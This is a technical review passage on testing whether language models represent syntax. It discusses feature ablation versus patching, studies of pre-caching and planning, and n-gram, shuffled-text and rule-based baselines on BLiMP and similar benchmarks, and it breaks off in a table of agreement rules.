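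Birardi and Paulo (2026) used stricter controls in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the capital of a different US state by changing groups of features that they had labelled. The first control changed the same number of random features, with the same spread over layers. The second changed the features with the highest estimated influence on the output, up to the same total influence as the labelled group. Over 2,450 swaps, changing the labelled features worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the random features and 4.2% for the high-influence ones.

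For early features, the first control is the right starting point, provided the random features are active at the same early words. The second control can't show whether early features matter, because it compares them with others that matter just as much. It is useful later for checking whether a label such as "subject noun" explains what the features do.

Finally, the researcher varies the opening words that should make no difference, for example by changing "the politician" to "the lawyer" or "a tourist". If a feature's effect disappears with "tourist", the feature may reflect the fact that politicians often sign bills. If the effect remains after every change of noun, the feature may represent something more general, such as the subject of the first clause.

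Varying the words also protects against wrong labels. Birardi and Paulo describe a feature that looked like a detector for "is" because it was most active on that word in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In other prompts it also peaked on "the" and "as", and those positions all came right before the word "capital". A feature that seems to detect "the" in garden-path sentences could likewise be tracking the noun that usually follows.

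### Why patching and ablation disagree

Activation patching would give a different answer from the ablation just described. In a transformer, the activity **h** at position *i* in layer *k* depends only on the previous layer's activity at positions 1 to *i*:

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{k} = F_k\left(\mathbf{h}_1^{k-1}, \dots, \mathbf{h}_i^{k-1}\right)$$

Let *x* be "After the politician rejected the bill" and *x′* be "After the politician arrived the bill". The first layer receives the same input at the three shared opening words, so its output there is the same for both sentences, and this is then true of each layer above. Each SAE feature therefore has the same value *a* in both sentences at each of those words.

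Marks and colleagues give formulas for both kinds of intervention, in which *do* means that the researcher sets the value by hand:

$$IE_{\text{patch}} = m\left(x \mid do(a = a')\right) - m(x)$$

$$IE_{\text{zero}} = m\left(x \mid do(a = 0)\right) - m(x)$$

Here *a′* is the feature's value in *x′*. At the first three words *a′* equals *a*, so patching changes nothing and the effect is exactly zero. This is true for every feature in every layer, no matter how much the model depends on that feature.

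Ablation can also detect the effect of a feature whose activity is the same in both sentences. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature has an activity of 3 at "politician" in both, and that setting it to zero lowers *m* from 0.20 to 0.05. Its ablation effect is −0.15, but its patching effect is zero because patching measures only the effect of activity that differs between the "rejected" and "arrived" sentences.

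The method used to build a circuit determines whether it can contain early features. Marks and colleagues built circuits for subject-verb agreement by patching between openings such as "The girl that the teacher sees" and "The girls that the teacher sees". Because both openings start with "The", a feature active on that first word could not enter those circuits, even if the model relied on it heavily. For their garden-path circuits, Hanna and Mueller used SAEs from the same work but scored each sentence against zero, so early features could appear. Finding early features in the garden-path circuits but not in the agreement circuits would not be evidence of a difference between the two tasks.

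Patching can still test an early feature if the second sentence has a different opening. One could record the feature's activity at "tourist" in "After the tourist rejected the bill" and insert it at "politician". This measures the effect of an irrelevant change of noun. It also keeps the feature within its normal range, whereas setting it to zero may not.

### A shift in preference or a loss of sensitivity

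An ablation that changes the model's output might do so in two quite different ways. The model might lean more towards one reading whatever the verb is, or it might respond less to the verb. To separate these, the researcher needs the result for both "rejected" and "arrived". A convenient measure is the log odds of the two continuations:

$$L = \log \frac{P(\text{comma})}{P(\text{was})}$$

The average of *L* over the two versions is the model's overall preference, and the difference between them is its sensitivity to the verb:

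$$B = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(L_{\text{rejected}} + L_{\text{arrived}}\right) \qquad S = L_{\text{rejected}} - L_{\text{arrived}}$$

The following numbers are invented:

| Condition | *L* after "rejected" | *L* after "arrived" | Preference *B* | Sensitivity *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| First feature off | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Second feature off | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

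The full model favours the comma in both versions, so it gets "arrived" wrong. Without the first feature, it gets both versions right, which doubles its accuracy, but its response to the verb is exactly as strong as before. Removing the second feature leaves accuracy unchanged but removes most of the response to the verb. Accuracy alone would therefore be a misleading measure of both features.

Hanna and Ameisen's experiments include a case of preference without sensitivity. They gave Qwen-3 models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer, "accountant", requires "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a", so they were right whenever the answer needed "a", despite having no sensitivity to the coming noun.

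Hanna and Mueller used the difference in probabilities, *m*, which is less suitable for this purpose. Suppose the comma and "was" are the only possible continuations, and *L* is 2 after "rejected" and 0 after "arrived". Then *m* is 0.76 after "rejected" and 0 after "arrived". If an ablation lowers both values of *L* by 1, *m* becomes 0.46 and −0.46. The gap in *m* grows from 0.76 to 0.92, which looks like greater sensitivity, but the gap in *L* is still 2.

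If *L* were the sum of a term for the opening and a term for the verb, the opening's term would cancel out of *S*, and ablating an early feature would change only *B*. A change in *S* therefore shows that the early feature alters how the model uses the verb.

This could happen in several ways. Information from "After" might reach the verb's position through attention and change which features become active there, or it might reach "bill" separately and combine with information about the verb. Hanna and Ameisen changed some features while holding the model's other features at their original values, which blocks indirect effects. The same method could help distinguish these possibilities in the garden-path case. One could switch off a feature at "After" while holding the features at the verb fixed. If the sensitivity comes back, the effect ran through the verb's features.

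A feature is more likely to be spurious if it changes sensitivity and also depends on an irrelevant choice of noun, such as "politician" instead of "lawyer". A change in sensitivity alone does not show that a feature is spurious, because even a model that handled these sentences correctly would need "After" to interpret "arrived".

### Early activity as an expectation

Even a pure shift in preference can be reasonable. A language model's task is to predict text, and some structures are more common than others after a given opening. Let *o* be the opening and *v* the words from the verb onwards. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the final noun is an object rather than the subject of the next clause:

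$$\log\frac{P(\text{object}\mid o,v)}{P(\text{subject}\mid o,v)} = \log\frac{P(\text{object}\mid o)}{P(\text{subject}\mid o)} + \log\frac{P(v\mid \text{object},o)}{P(v\mid \text{subject},o)}$$

The first term on the right is an expectation based on the opening alone. A model that predicted perfectly would need something like it, and features active before the verb could supply it. Hanna and Mueller suggest that features active on almost all text could act as this kind of prior.

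Suppose object readings are four times as common after such openings. If "signed the bill" is equally likely under both readings, the odds stay at 4 to 1, and the expectation alone determines which reading is more likely. If "rejected the bill" is a thousand times more likely under the object reading, the odds rise to 4,000 to 1. If "arrived the bill" is a thousand times less likely under the object reading, the odds fall to 1 to 250. In the last two cases, the verb determines which reading is more likely, and the expectation hardly matters.

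Hanna and Mueller computed their feature scores on the ambiguous sentences, with verbs like "signed", where an expectation has the most legitimate influence. The versions with "rejected" and "arrived" would be a better place to look for a fault, because an early feature should not be able to change the model's choice there. It might do so in Pythia-70m, which was almost undecided after "arrived", so a small shift in preference could be enough.

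Researchers could also test the frequency explanation by counting how often different openings lead to each structure in a large collection of text, then comparing these frequencies with the size of the early features' effects. If the effects follow the frequencies, the features probably carry an expectation about which structure will come next. If the effects vary with some other property of the opening, such as its length, this explanation fails. Even if the effects do follow the frequencies, the model would be relying on frequency in a test meant to measure grammar, so the features could both help prediction and inflate the test score.

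### Early activity as preparation

Early activity might also help the model predict a later word. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguished two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one word that does not help predict the next word but will help later. Under their "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, the model computes only what it needs for the next word, and some of this also turns out to be useful later.

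When a model predicts a word badly, ordinary training adjusts the computation at that position and at the earlier positions that feed into it through attention. Wu and colleagues blocked the adjustments to earlier positions and called the resulting models myopic, because their training does not reward pre-caching, which is computing information at one position for use at later ones. The difference in performance between ordinary and myopic models measures how much pre-caching helps.

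An ordinary two-layer transformer learned an artificial task that required advance computation, while a myopic one did little better than always answering zero. The difference was small on English text. A 124-million-parameter model with GPT-2's architecture reached a loss (average prediction error) of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier words at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of earlier words, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. Pre-caching was more important in larger Pythia models and was no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters. On this evidence, pre-caching is a less likely explanation for early features in Pythia-70m than in Gemma-2-2b.

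In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) added another possibility, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the model may also compute it where it has no use. A detector for "the" could be active before the verb only because detecting "the" helps elsewhere.

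Rofin and colleagues also trained very small models on children's stories. Myopic training raised these models' loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger increase than in GPT-2. But parts of speech and grammatical relations were about as easy to read from the myopic models' activity as from the ordinary models'. They conclude that models can learn simple syntax without pre-caching. The larger increase does not contradict the GPT-2 result, because the two studies used different texts and model sizes, but it does mean that we cannot safely generalise that small models hardly pre-cache.

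For trained models, Rofin and colleagues propose a measure that would fit into the procedure for early features. They switch off a feature at position *i* and record the change *d*<sub>j</sub> in the model's predictions for each later position *j*. They then divide the total change at more distant positions by the change at the very next one:

$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A low *Q* for a feature at "politician" would mean that the feature mainly helps to predict the verb, so its effect on the comma would probably be a by-product. A high *Q* would point to pre-caching. In Gemma 2 2B, the features with extreme values tended to relate to code and other formal text. Features with a high *Q* contributed less than others to predicting tokens several places ahead, which Rofin and colleagues regard as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. *Q* describes only the finished model, so it cannot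 establish which kind of training signal produced a feature.

Planning is a more demanding form of preparation. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word or concept meets two conditions. The representation must cause the model to produce that word or concept later (forward planning), and it must cause the model to produce a context in which that word or concept fits (backward planning). Being able to read a future word from the model's activity is not enough. If a model always produces the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict many of its future outputs, even though the task needs no planning.

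They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using features from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the output of part of a layer from its input. In "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" were active at "is", before the model had produced "an". Switching off such features made the models worse at choosing the article when "an" was correct, and multiplying their activity by five helped models that had chosen wrongly. Both changes had little effect when "a" was correct. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an".

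Hanna and Ameisen found little planning over longer distances. In a rhyming-couplet task, they changed the models' rhyme features at the end of the first line. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words leading up to it did not make the new rhyme any more likely than the original words did, so there was no strong sign of backward planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* contrasts this with an earlier study by Lindsey and colleagues, which found that Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared both the rhyme and the words before it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes on three model families and found that information compatible with planning emerges at the line break as models grow. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, probing alone cannot show that a model uses such information to plan.

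The "accountant" features fire before the word they promote, but after "handles financial records", the evidence for that word. They show that features can usefully fire before the output. For garden-path sentences, however, an early feature is one that fires before the evidence, and these do not.

Standard garden-path tests also cannot establish backward planning, because the researcher supplies "signed the bill" and the model cannot choose the words that lead up to a comma or "was". To test for planning, a researcher would have to let the model continue from "After the politician", change the early feature, and check whether the later continuation and the words before it change in a coordinated way.

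### Separating predictable activity from new activity

Part of a model's activity at "bill" may also carry over from "After the politician", and a standard SAE does not separate this part from what the later words add. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that SAEs wrongly treat the activity at each word as independent of the activity at earlier words. In the two models examined, the preceding 500 tokens predicted up to 80% of the variance in activity at a word.

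Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides the activity at position *t* into two parts:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_{p,t} + \mathbf{x}_{n,t}$$

An attention step builds the predictable part, **x**<sub>p,t</sub>, as a weighted mixture of activity at earlier words. An SAE then encodes the remainder, **x**<sub>n,t</sub>, as new information. Lubana and colleagues trained this system on Gemma-2-2B's activity over a billion tokens, and it reconstructed that activity about as accurately as standard SAEs.

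They used GPT-5 to write 50 garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, each with an unambiguous control such as "The sailors man the boat". They averaged the codes within the subject, verb and object, and measured how similar the averages were. They reasoned that if the codes reflect the correct structure, the similarities should be about the same in both kinds of sentence, and the verb should resemble the object more than the subject. The similarities hardly differed between garden-path sentences and controls in the predictable part, but they differed a great deal in the new part and in standard SAEs.

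Lubana and colleagues conclude that the predictable part captures the correct parse, but a less interesting explanation is also possible. The predictable part changes slowly from word to word, so it may give similar results for the two kinds of sentence because it depends little on which words they contain. The activity at "The old" and "man" also cannot reflect "the boat", which comes later. Similarity between codes does not show that the model uses them, and the researchers did not intervene on the garden-path sentences. They did intervene on a different task, in which Gemma-2-2B had to follow connections between words in a hidden network. Swapping the predictable part there changed the predictions as expected for four of nine target words.

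Lubana and colleagues also found that, in stories, standard SAE codes mostly grouped words by identity, so that one "and" resembled another wherever it occurred. Most of the features in Hanna and Mueller's Pythia-70m circuits were also detectors for single words. These detectors may be so common partly because of how SAEs divide up a model's activity, although Lubana and colleagues did not test Pythia-70m.

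Temporal Feature Analysis alone does not isolate early information. At "bill", the predictable part can draw on "signed" as well as "politician", so it mixes relevant and irrelevant words. The verb is a more useful position because the predictable part can draw only on the early words there. But the verb still helps determine how much weight each earlier word receives, so the predictable part can differ between "rejected" and "arrived". Removing it at the verb would therefore remove some of the verb's own influence as well as that of the early words.

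## What systems without syntax score on the same tests

Researchers can also check a grammar test without examining a model's internals, by giving the test to a system that lacks the grammar being tested. If that system passes, a language model's pass is weak evidence that the model has the grammar. The usual choice is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous *n* − 1 words by counting how often word sequences occur in a text. A bigram model uses one previous word, and a 5-gram model uses four. Neither represents subjects, objects or clauses.

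### Forming questions from pairs of words

English speakers turn "The man who is hungry is ordering dinner" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, which gives "Is the man who is hungry ordering dinner?" Moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who hungry is ordering dinner?" The correct rule depends on which "is" belongs to the main clause, not on which comes first. Children do not seem to go through a stage of moving the wrong one, although they rarely hear such questions. Noam Chomsky and other linguists used the example to argue that some knowledge of grammar is innate.

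Reali and Christiansen (2005), in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, answered that ordinary word statistics might be enough. An earlier conference version, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument*, describes the method. They trained n-gram models on about 10,000 sentences that nine mothers had spoken to children under two. None of these sentences was a question of the relevant type. They then tested the models on 100 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical questions. The bigram model gave the grammatical version the higher probability in 95 pairs, and the trigram model in 92.

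The bigram model estimated the probability of a word *w*<sub>i</sub> after the word *w*<sub>i−1</sub> as

$$P(w_i \mid w_{i-1}) = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_{i-1}w_i)}{c(w_{i-1})} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{c(w_i)}{N}$$

where *c* is a count in the training text and *N* is the total number of words. If a pair of words never occurs in the text, the first term is zero, and the estimate depends only on how common the second word is.

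Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment and got 87 pairs out of 100 right. They then worked out which word pairs were responsible. Take "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" Only three word pairs in each question are missing from the other:

| Version | Word pairs found only in this version |
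|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is, is crying, crying hurt |
| Ungrammatical | who crying, crying is, is hurt |

The word pairs "is crying" and "who crying" have the same second word, and neither occurs in the training text, so they get the same estimated probability and cancel out. The same is true of "crying hurt" and "is hurt". The remaining pairs are "who is" and "crying is". Only "who is" occurs in the text, which makes its estimated probability about 19 times as high, so the grammatical question gets the higher probability.

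Because of the template, every grammatical question in the test contained "who is" or "that is". Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 correct answers to these two word pairs. The training text contained the pairs 35 times, but never in a relative clause. They came from sentences like "Who is in there?" and "That is a rose." The model succeeded because the English relative pronouns "who" and "that" happen to have the same form as a question word and a demonstrative.

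Kam and colleagues then removed this accident in several ways:

| Test | Correct | Incorrect | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition of the original | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Relative pronouns marked as separate words ("who-rel") | 18% | 36% | 46% |
| Relative pronouns replaced by "the" | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49% | 51% | 0% |
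| Comparable questions in Dutch | 32.5% | 55% | 12.5% |

The column of correct answers slightly understates the model's performance because it gives no credit for ties. If each tie counts as half a point, the model scores 60% on the "wagon" questions and between 39% and 49% on the other variants. These scores are still far below 87%, although the same grammatical rule covers all these questions.

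Kam and colleagues do not conclude that statistical learning must fail here. At the time, researchers had tested stronger models, including a neural network, only on the original type of question, which the simplest model could already handle. Kam and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims a system has learned something from data also identify which data it learned from.

### Priming with scrambled sentences

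Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, applied the same kind of control to a test for neural networks that Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen published in 2019. The test imitates priming, people's tendency to expect a sentence structure more strongly just after encountering it.

Prasad and colleagues trained 75 LSTMs, an older type of network than the transformer, on text from Wikipedia. They gave each network a little extra training on 20 sentences of one type and measured how far surprisal fell on 50 new sentences. Five of the seven sentence types contained different kinds of relative clause, such as "The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers" and "The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers." The other two used similar words but joined clauses with a conjunction. Surprisal fell further when both sets of sentences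 were of the same type. Prasad and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the networks represent abstract structure.

Kodner and Gupta's first baseline was an n-gram model that used sequences of up to four words. For six of the seven sentence types, its surprisal also fell further on sentences of the same type, and five of these differences were statistically significant. The difference was reversed for one kind of passive relative clause. An n-gram model can produce these results because the types differ in their word sequences. For example, "that the" is common in sentences like the one about the cake but does not occur in the relative clause about the baker.

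For the second baseline, they took LSTMs trained on normal text and scrambled the words of the 20 extra training sentences, but left the test sentences intact. The effect again appeared in six of the seven types, and this time it was significant in all six. Scrambling destroys sentence structure but keeps the words. Prasad and colleagues had required every sentence to make sense, so sentences of one type tended to contain similar kinds of words.

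In this second baseline, the networks had already been trained on ordinary Wikipedia text and may have learned a good deal of syntax from it. Only the extra training lacked syntax. The result therefore shows that the priming effect can arise without any structure to prime, but not how a network without syntax would behave.

The baselines also reproduced only part of the original result. Prasad and colleagues found that training on relative clauses helped more with other relative clauses than with conjunctions, and vice versa. The n-gram model showed this pattern clearly only after training on conjunctions, while the scrambled LSTMs showed it only after training on relative clauses and showed the reverse after training on conjunctions. Both baselines had smaller effects than the original networks, and the n-gram model's effects were an order of magnitude smaller than those of the scrambled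 LSTMs.

Kodner and Gupta suspect that the original effect combines word order with similarity of vocabulary, because each baseline succeeded roughly where the other failed. That is plausible, but they did not build a system with both kinds of information and no syntax. Their criticism of the test itself is stronger. Prasad and colleagues asked whether there was an effect without saying how large it needed to be, so the baselines met the same standard.

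### N-gram scores on BLiMP

Warstadt and colleagues included a baseline in BLiMP from the start. Their 5-gram model learned from 3.1 billion tokens and chose the acceptable sentence in 61.2% of pairs, against 81.5% for GPT-2. The gap between the two varies a great deal from one phenomenon to another:

| Phenomenon | Example of the error | 5-gram | GPT-2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular forms | Aaron broken the unicycle | 79.5% | 84.1% | 4.6 |
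| Argument structure | Rose wasn't boasting Mark | 71.9% | 78.3% | 6.4 |
| Control and raising | There was unable to be a fish escaping | 68.5% | 80.5% | 12.0 |
| Island effects | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2% | 70.6% | 13.4 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped himself | 64.4% | 80.1% | 15.7 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew at most six guys | 53.5% | 71.3% | 17.8 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew that many waiters find | 60.2% | 81.3% | 21.1 |
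| Determiner-noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chairs | 70.0% | 93.3% | 23.3 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgusts Kayla | 60.3% | 89.0% | 28.7 |
| Negative polarity | The truck has ever tipped over | 45.5% | 78.9% | 33.4 |
| Ellipsis | Stacey cleans a few important | 36.9% | 86.6% | 49.7 |
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted herself | 47.9% | 99.6% | 51.7 |

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that local word statistics alone probably cannot solve BLiMP. The overall score supports this conclusion, but GPT-2's 84.1% on irregular forms is weak evidence of syntactic knowledge, because a 5-gram model, which only counts word sequences, scores 79.5%. GPT-2's scores on ellipsis and negative polarity are more informative, because the 5-gram model scored below 50% on both, so local statistics tended to favour the wrong sentence.

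Even within one phenomenon, an average score can hide large differences between types of sentence. In "Ron saw that man", the words that must agree, "that" and "man", are adjacent. Putting an adjective between them ("that nice man") lowered the 5-gram model's accuracy by 35 points on average, but the neural models' accuracy by only 3 to 5. When an attractor (a noun that differs in number from the subject) came between subject and verb, as in "The sisters of Cheryl bake", the 5-gram model usually chose wrongly. GPT-2 stayed above chance but lost 22 points, so distance and nearby nouns affected it too.

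In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues point out that the subject is always the first noun in BLiMP's subject-verb agreement sets, including the two with attractors. A system without syntax would therefore pass all of them if it made the verb agree with the first noun. The 5-gram model fails with attractors because it uses only the previous four words, but a neural network that uses more context could succeed without representing subjects.

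They then wrote a simple rule for each of BLiMP's 67 sets. One rule rejects any sentence that contains "ever", and it is always right in several of the negative polarity sets. Another counts the words that end in "s" and chooses the sentence with an even number of them. It picks "Many girls insulted themselves" over "Many girls insulted herself" and is right in about 80% of such pairs. Together the rules scored 84.35%, higher than GPT-2 in 2019 and the 74 to 80% that Hardy and Padó reported for their six models in 2026.

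People wrote these rules while looking at the test. A language model never sees the test pairs side by side in training, so it has no particular reason to count words ending in "s". The rules show that surface properties are enough to answer most of the test, but that doesn't make it likely that any model uses them. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues don't claim that models do, though they consider it hard to rule out.

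An n-gram model trained on the same text as a neural model makes a fairer comparison. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models, one of which used only parts of speech, on the child-directed speech used for BabyBERTa, a small transformer. They tested the models on Zorro, a benchmark modelled on BLiMP with a vocabulary suited to models trained on such speech. BabyBERTa scored 78.91%, the part-of-speech model 57.59%, and the other 5-gram model 63.44%. At least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of Zorro's 23 sets.

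That study's "oracle", which counts a pair as correct when either 5-gram model is right, reached 83.43%, higher than BabyBERTa, but two coin tosses would score 75% by that standard. The text also gives 78.91% as the 5-gram model's Zorro score in arguing that Zorro is much easier than BLiMP, but the tables list that number as BabyBERTa's score. In the tables, the same 5-gram model scored 63.44% on Zorro and 50.72% on BLiMP. Zorro still looks easier, and simple rules solved 93.97% of it, but part of the gap between the two scores could come from BLiMP's less familiar vocabulary.

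Researchers still use tests of this kind. *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024) uses Zorro to select models that grasp basic English grammar, and its current version cites two studies from 2025 that also used Zorro. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for models trained on amounts of text closer to what a person encounters, adopted BLiMP as part of its evaluation in 2023. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes a newer collection, PoSH-Bench, with 4,500 pairs in nine categories. Its pairs also come from templates, so it needs the same controls. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, finds that BLiMP scores generally rise with the size of the model and the amount of training text. It also warns that a composite score weights very different cases equally, which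 can hide differences in difficulty and relevance.

### Comparing a model with its baseline

If systems with and without syntax both pass a test, a pass is not evidence of which kind of system a model is. The model may still have the grammar, just as a student may know algebra even if others passed the same exam by guessing. If a baseline without syntax scores poorly on the test, that rules out only the method the baseline uses, and other methods without syntax might still pass.

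Researchers can learn more about the model by comparing its answers with the baseline's on each sentence. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues did this with sentences from linguistics publications, which are more varied than BLiMP's and come with ratings from many speakers. BabyBERTa models' scores for these sentences correlated very highly with a trigram model's probabilities. All the neural models' scores correlated much better with one another than with people's ratings.

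Vázquez Martínez and colleagues suspect on these grounds that small models behave much like the trigram model. But the correlation almost disappeared when they corrected the trigram score for sentence length and word frequency. BabyBERTa's scores may therefore correlate with the trigram model's mainly because both models give low probabilities to long sentences and rare words, whatever the word order. Those effects largely cancel out in a good minimal pair. The trigram model did match BabyBERTa's accuracy when they turned the sentences into pairs, which is better evidence that these pairs don't distinguish the two models. So the dataset they recommend in place of BLiMP needs baselines as much as BLiMP does.

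### Training on shuffled or random text

N-gram models are much weaker learners than transformers, so a low n-gram score may reflect poor learning as well as missing syntax. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by training a transformer on books and Wikipedia with the words of every sentence in random order. They used RoBERTa, a masked model with 125 million parameters. A model trained this way can learn which words occur together, but not which orders are grammatical.

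They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on particular tasks with normal sentences. Most of the tasks concern meaning, such as identifying whether two questions are equivalent. On average, the shuffled model's accuracy was only 3.3 points below the normal model's. In PAWS, a test designed to require word order, the task is to classify whether two sentences with nearly the same words are paraphrases. The shuffled model scored 89.7% and the normal one 94.5%.

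Other versions of the experiment help explain this result. When Sinha and colleagues kept some runs of up to four words together during shuffling, the drop in accuracy shrank to 1.3 points. When they drew words at random according to frequency, so that the words in a sentence were unrelated, accuracy fell by 18 points. A model trained on normal text without position information scored 57.2% on PAWS, little better than an untrained network.

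The shuffled model had information about position and saw normal sentences during fine-tuning, so it may have learned what it needed to know about word order at that stage. The results show that the tasks require little knowledge of syntax from pretraining, but they do not show that the fine-tuned model ignores syntax.

One task, CoLA, did concern grammar. Models classify single sentences as acceptable or not, and the score is a correlation, here multiplied by 100. The normal model scored 52 and the shuffled one 31, but scores varied so much between runs (standard deviations of 21 and 10) that the comparison means little. Sinha and colleagues also gave the models grammar tests without any further training, and the shuffled models did worse on these. But when they trained a separate classifier to extract syntactic information from the models' internal activity, the shuffled models sometimes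 scored close to the normal one. This is a reason to prefer tests of a model's own predictions over trained classifiers as evidence of syntax.

An untrained network is another useful comparison, because it may not score exactly 50%, the score expected from guessing. *Information Retrieval for ZeroSpeech 2021* (2021) reports on a competition that used a spoken version of BLiMP with synthesised sentences. The best entry scored 54% and an LSTM with random weights scored 52.9%, so the untrained network achieved 2.9 of the best entry's 4 points above chance.

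### How the choice of verb affects the score

Tests of subject-verb agreement usually compare the two forms of a few verbs chosen by the researcher. Newman and colleagues argue in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2021) that this mixes up whether a model applies the rule to every verb with whether it is likely to produce a correct verb when generating text. They propose a separate score for each. The equally weighted score counts every verb equally. The model-weighted score measures how much probability the model gives to correct forms, so more probable verbs count for more.

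Suppose a model assigns these invented probabilities after "The keys to the cabinet":

| Verb | Plural form | Singular form |
|---|---|---|
| be | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| look | 0.0100 | 0.0040 |
| gleam | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| rust | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The model prefers the correct plural form for two of the four verbs, so its equally weighted score is 50%. The correct forms have a total probability of 0.2102 out of 0.2647, so its model-weighted score is 79%. The model would score 100% on a test that used only "be" and 0% on one that used only "rust".

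Common verbs appear in many word sequences that a model can memorise, so success on "are" is weaker evidence of a general rule than success on "gleam". The weighted score is more useful for estimating how often the model will write an ungrammatical sentence, because the model will hardly ever write "gleam" here.

### One model, four scores

The way a test combines its items matters as much as the choice of verbs. Take a model whose log odds in favour of the plural verb are

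$$L = \log\frac{P(\text{plural verb})}{P(\text{singular verb})} = \begin{cases} 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 & \text{after a plural subject} \\ 1.0 - 0.4 = 0.6 & \text{after a singular subject} \end{cases}$$

Both values are positive, so the model always chooses the plural verb, but its preference is weaker after a singular subject. Its overall preference *B* is 1.0, and its sensitivity *S* to the subject is 0.8. Early checkpoints of Pythia models always choose the singular instead.

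| Scoring method | Score |
|---|---|
| Items answered correctly, half of them plural | 50% |
| Items answered correctly, four fifths of them plural | 80% |
| Pairs in which both the plural and the singular item are correct | 0% |
| Pairs in which the plural verb is more probable after the plural subject | 100% |

The 80% could pass for a partly learned rule, but it comes entirely from the composition of the test. A program that printed "are" every time would get the same 50%, 80% and 0%. Only the last method distinguishes the model from that program, which would produce a tie in every pair. (The last method assumes here that the two verb forms together have the same probability after both subjects. If a verb of any kind is more likely after one of them, it is safer to compare the log odds.)

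A model gets both items in a pair right only if half its sensitivity is larger than its preference. Here, half the sensitivity is 0.4 and the preference is 1.0. A model could go from 0% to 100% on the strict measure by losing its preference for the plural, without changing how it responds to the subject. The comparison across subjects has the opposite weakness, since a model with a sensitivity of 0.001 would also score 100%. Reporting *B* and *S* avoids both problems.

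Warstadt and colleagues compared several such methods on the parts of BLiMP that allow it. One compares the probabilities of two verbs after the same opening, and another compares the probability of the same verb after two different openings. A third uses the probability of the complete sentence. The results were similar when averaged over many sets, but differed in particular cases. Transformer-XL, another of the models from 2019, scored much lower on subject-verb agreement when tested with complete sentences, probably because differences in the probability of irrelevant words at the end often outweighed the difference at the verb.

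A response to the right word still doesn't show how the model uses that word. In Hanna and Mueller's garden-path sentences, a 5-gram model predicting the word after "After the politician signed the bill" uses only "politician signed the bill". If its training text contained enough similar sequences, its prediction could change when "arrived" replaces "signed", even though it has no access to "After". In "After the politician signed the long and complicated bill", the verb is too far back to affect the 5-gram model's prediction. A language model that still responded to the verb there would be doing something a 5-gram model cannot.

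## Why correct answers leave the underlying rule open

A test has a finite number of items, and more than one rule can produce the same answers to them. A 5-gram model and a transformer can reach the same answer by different rules, and so can two transformers.

### Rules that agree on every item

Take a test with *n* sentences, where sentence *x*<sub>i</sub> has the correct answer *y*<sub>i</sub>. A rule *r* is any procedure that turns a sentence into an answer. Its score is the share of sentences for which the two match:

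$$\text{score}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[r(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

If two rules give the same answer to every sentence in a benchmark, they get the same score. If they disagree on a fraction *d* of the sentences, their scores can differ by at most *d*. Suppose the right rule and a shortcut give different answers to only 20 of 1,000 sentences. A system that uses the shortcut and gets all 20 wrong still scores 98%.

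Subject-verb agreement is a simple example. The table lists the verb form that each of three rules gives after four openings:

| Opening | Agree with the subject | Agree with the first noun | Agree with the most recent noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys | plural | plural | plural |
| The keys to the cabinet | plural | plural | singular |
| The guards knew the key | singular | plural | singular |
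| The guards knew the key to the cabinets | singular | plural | plural |

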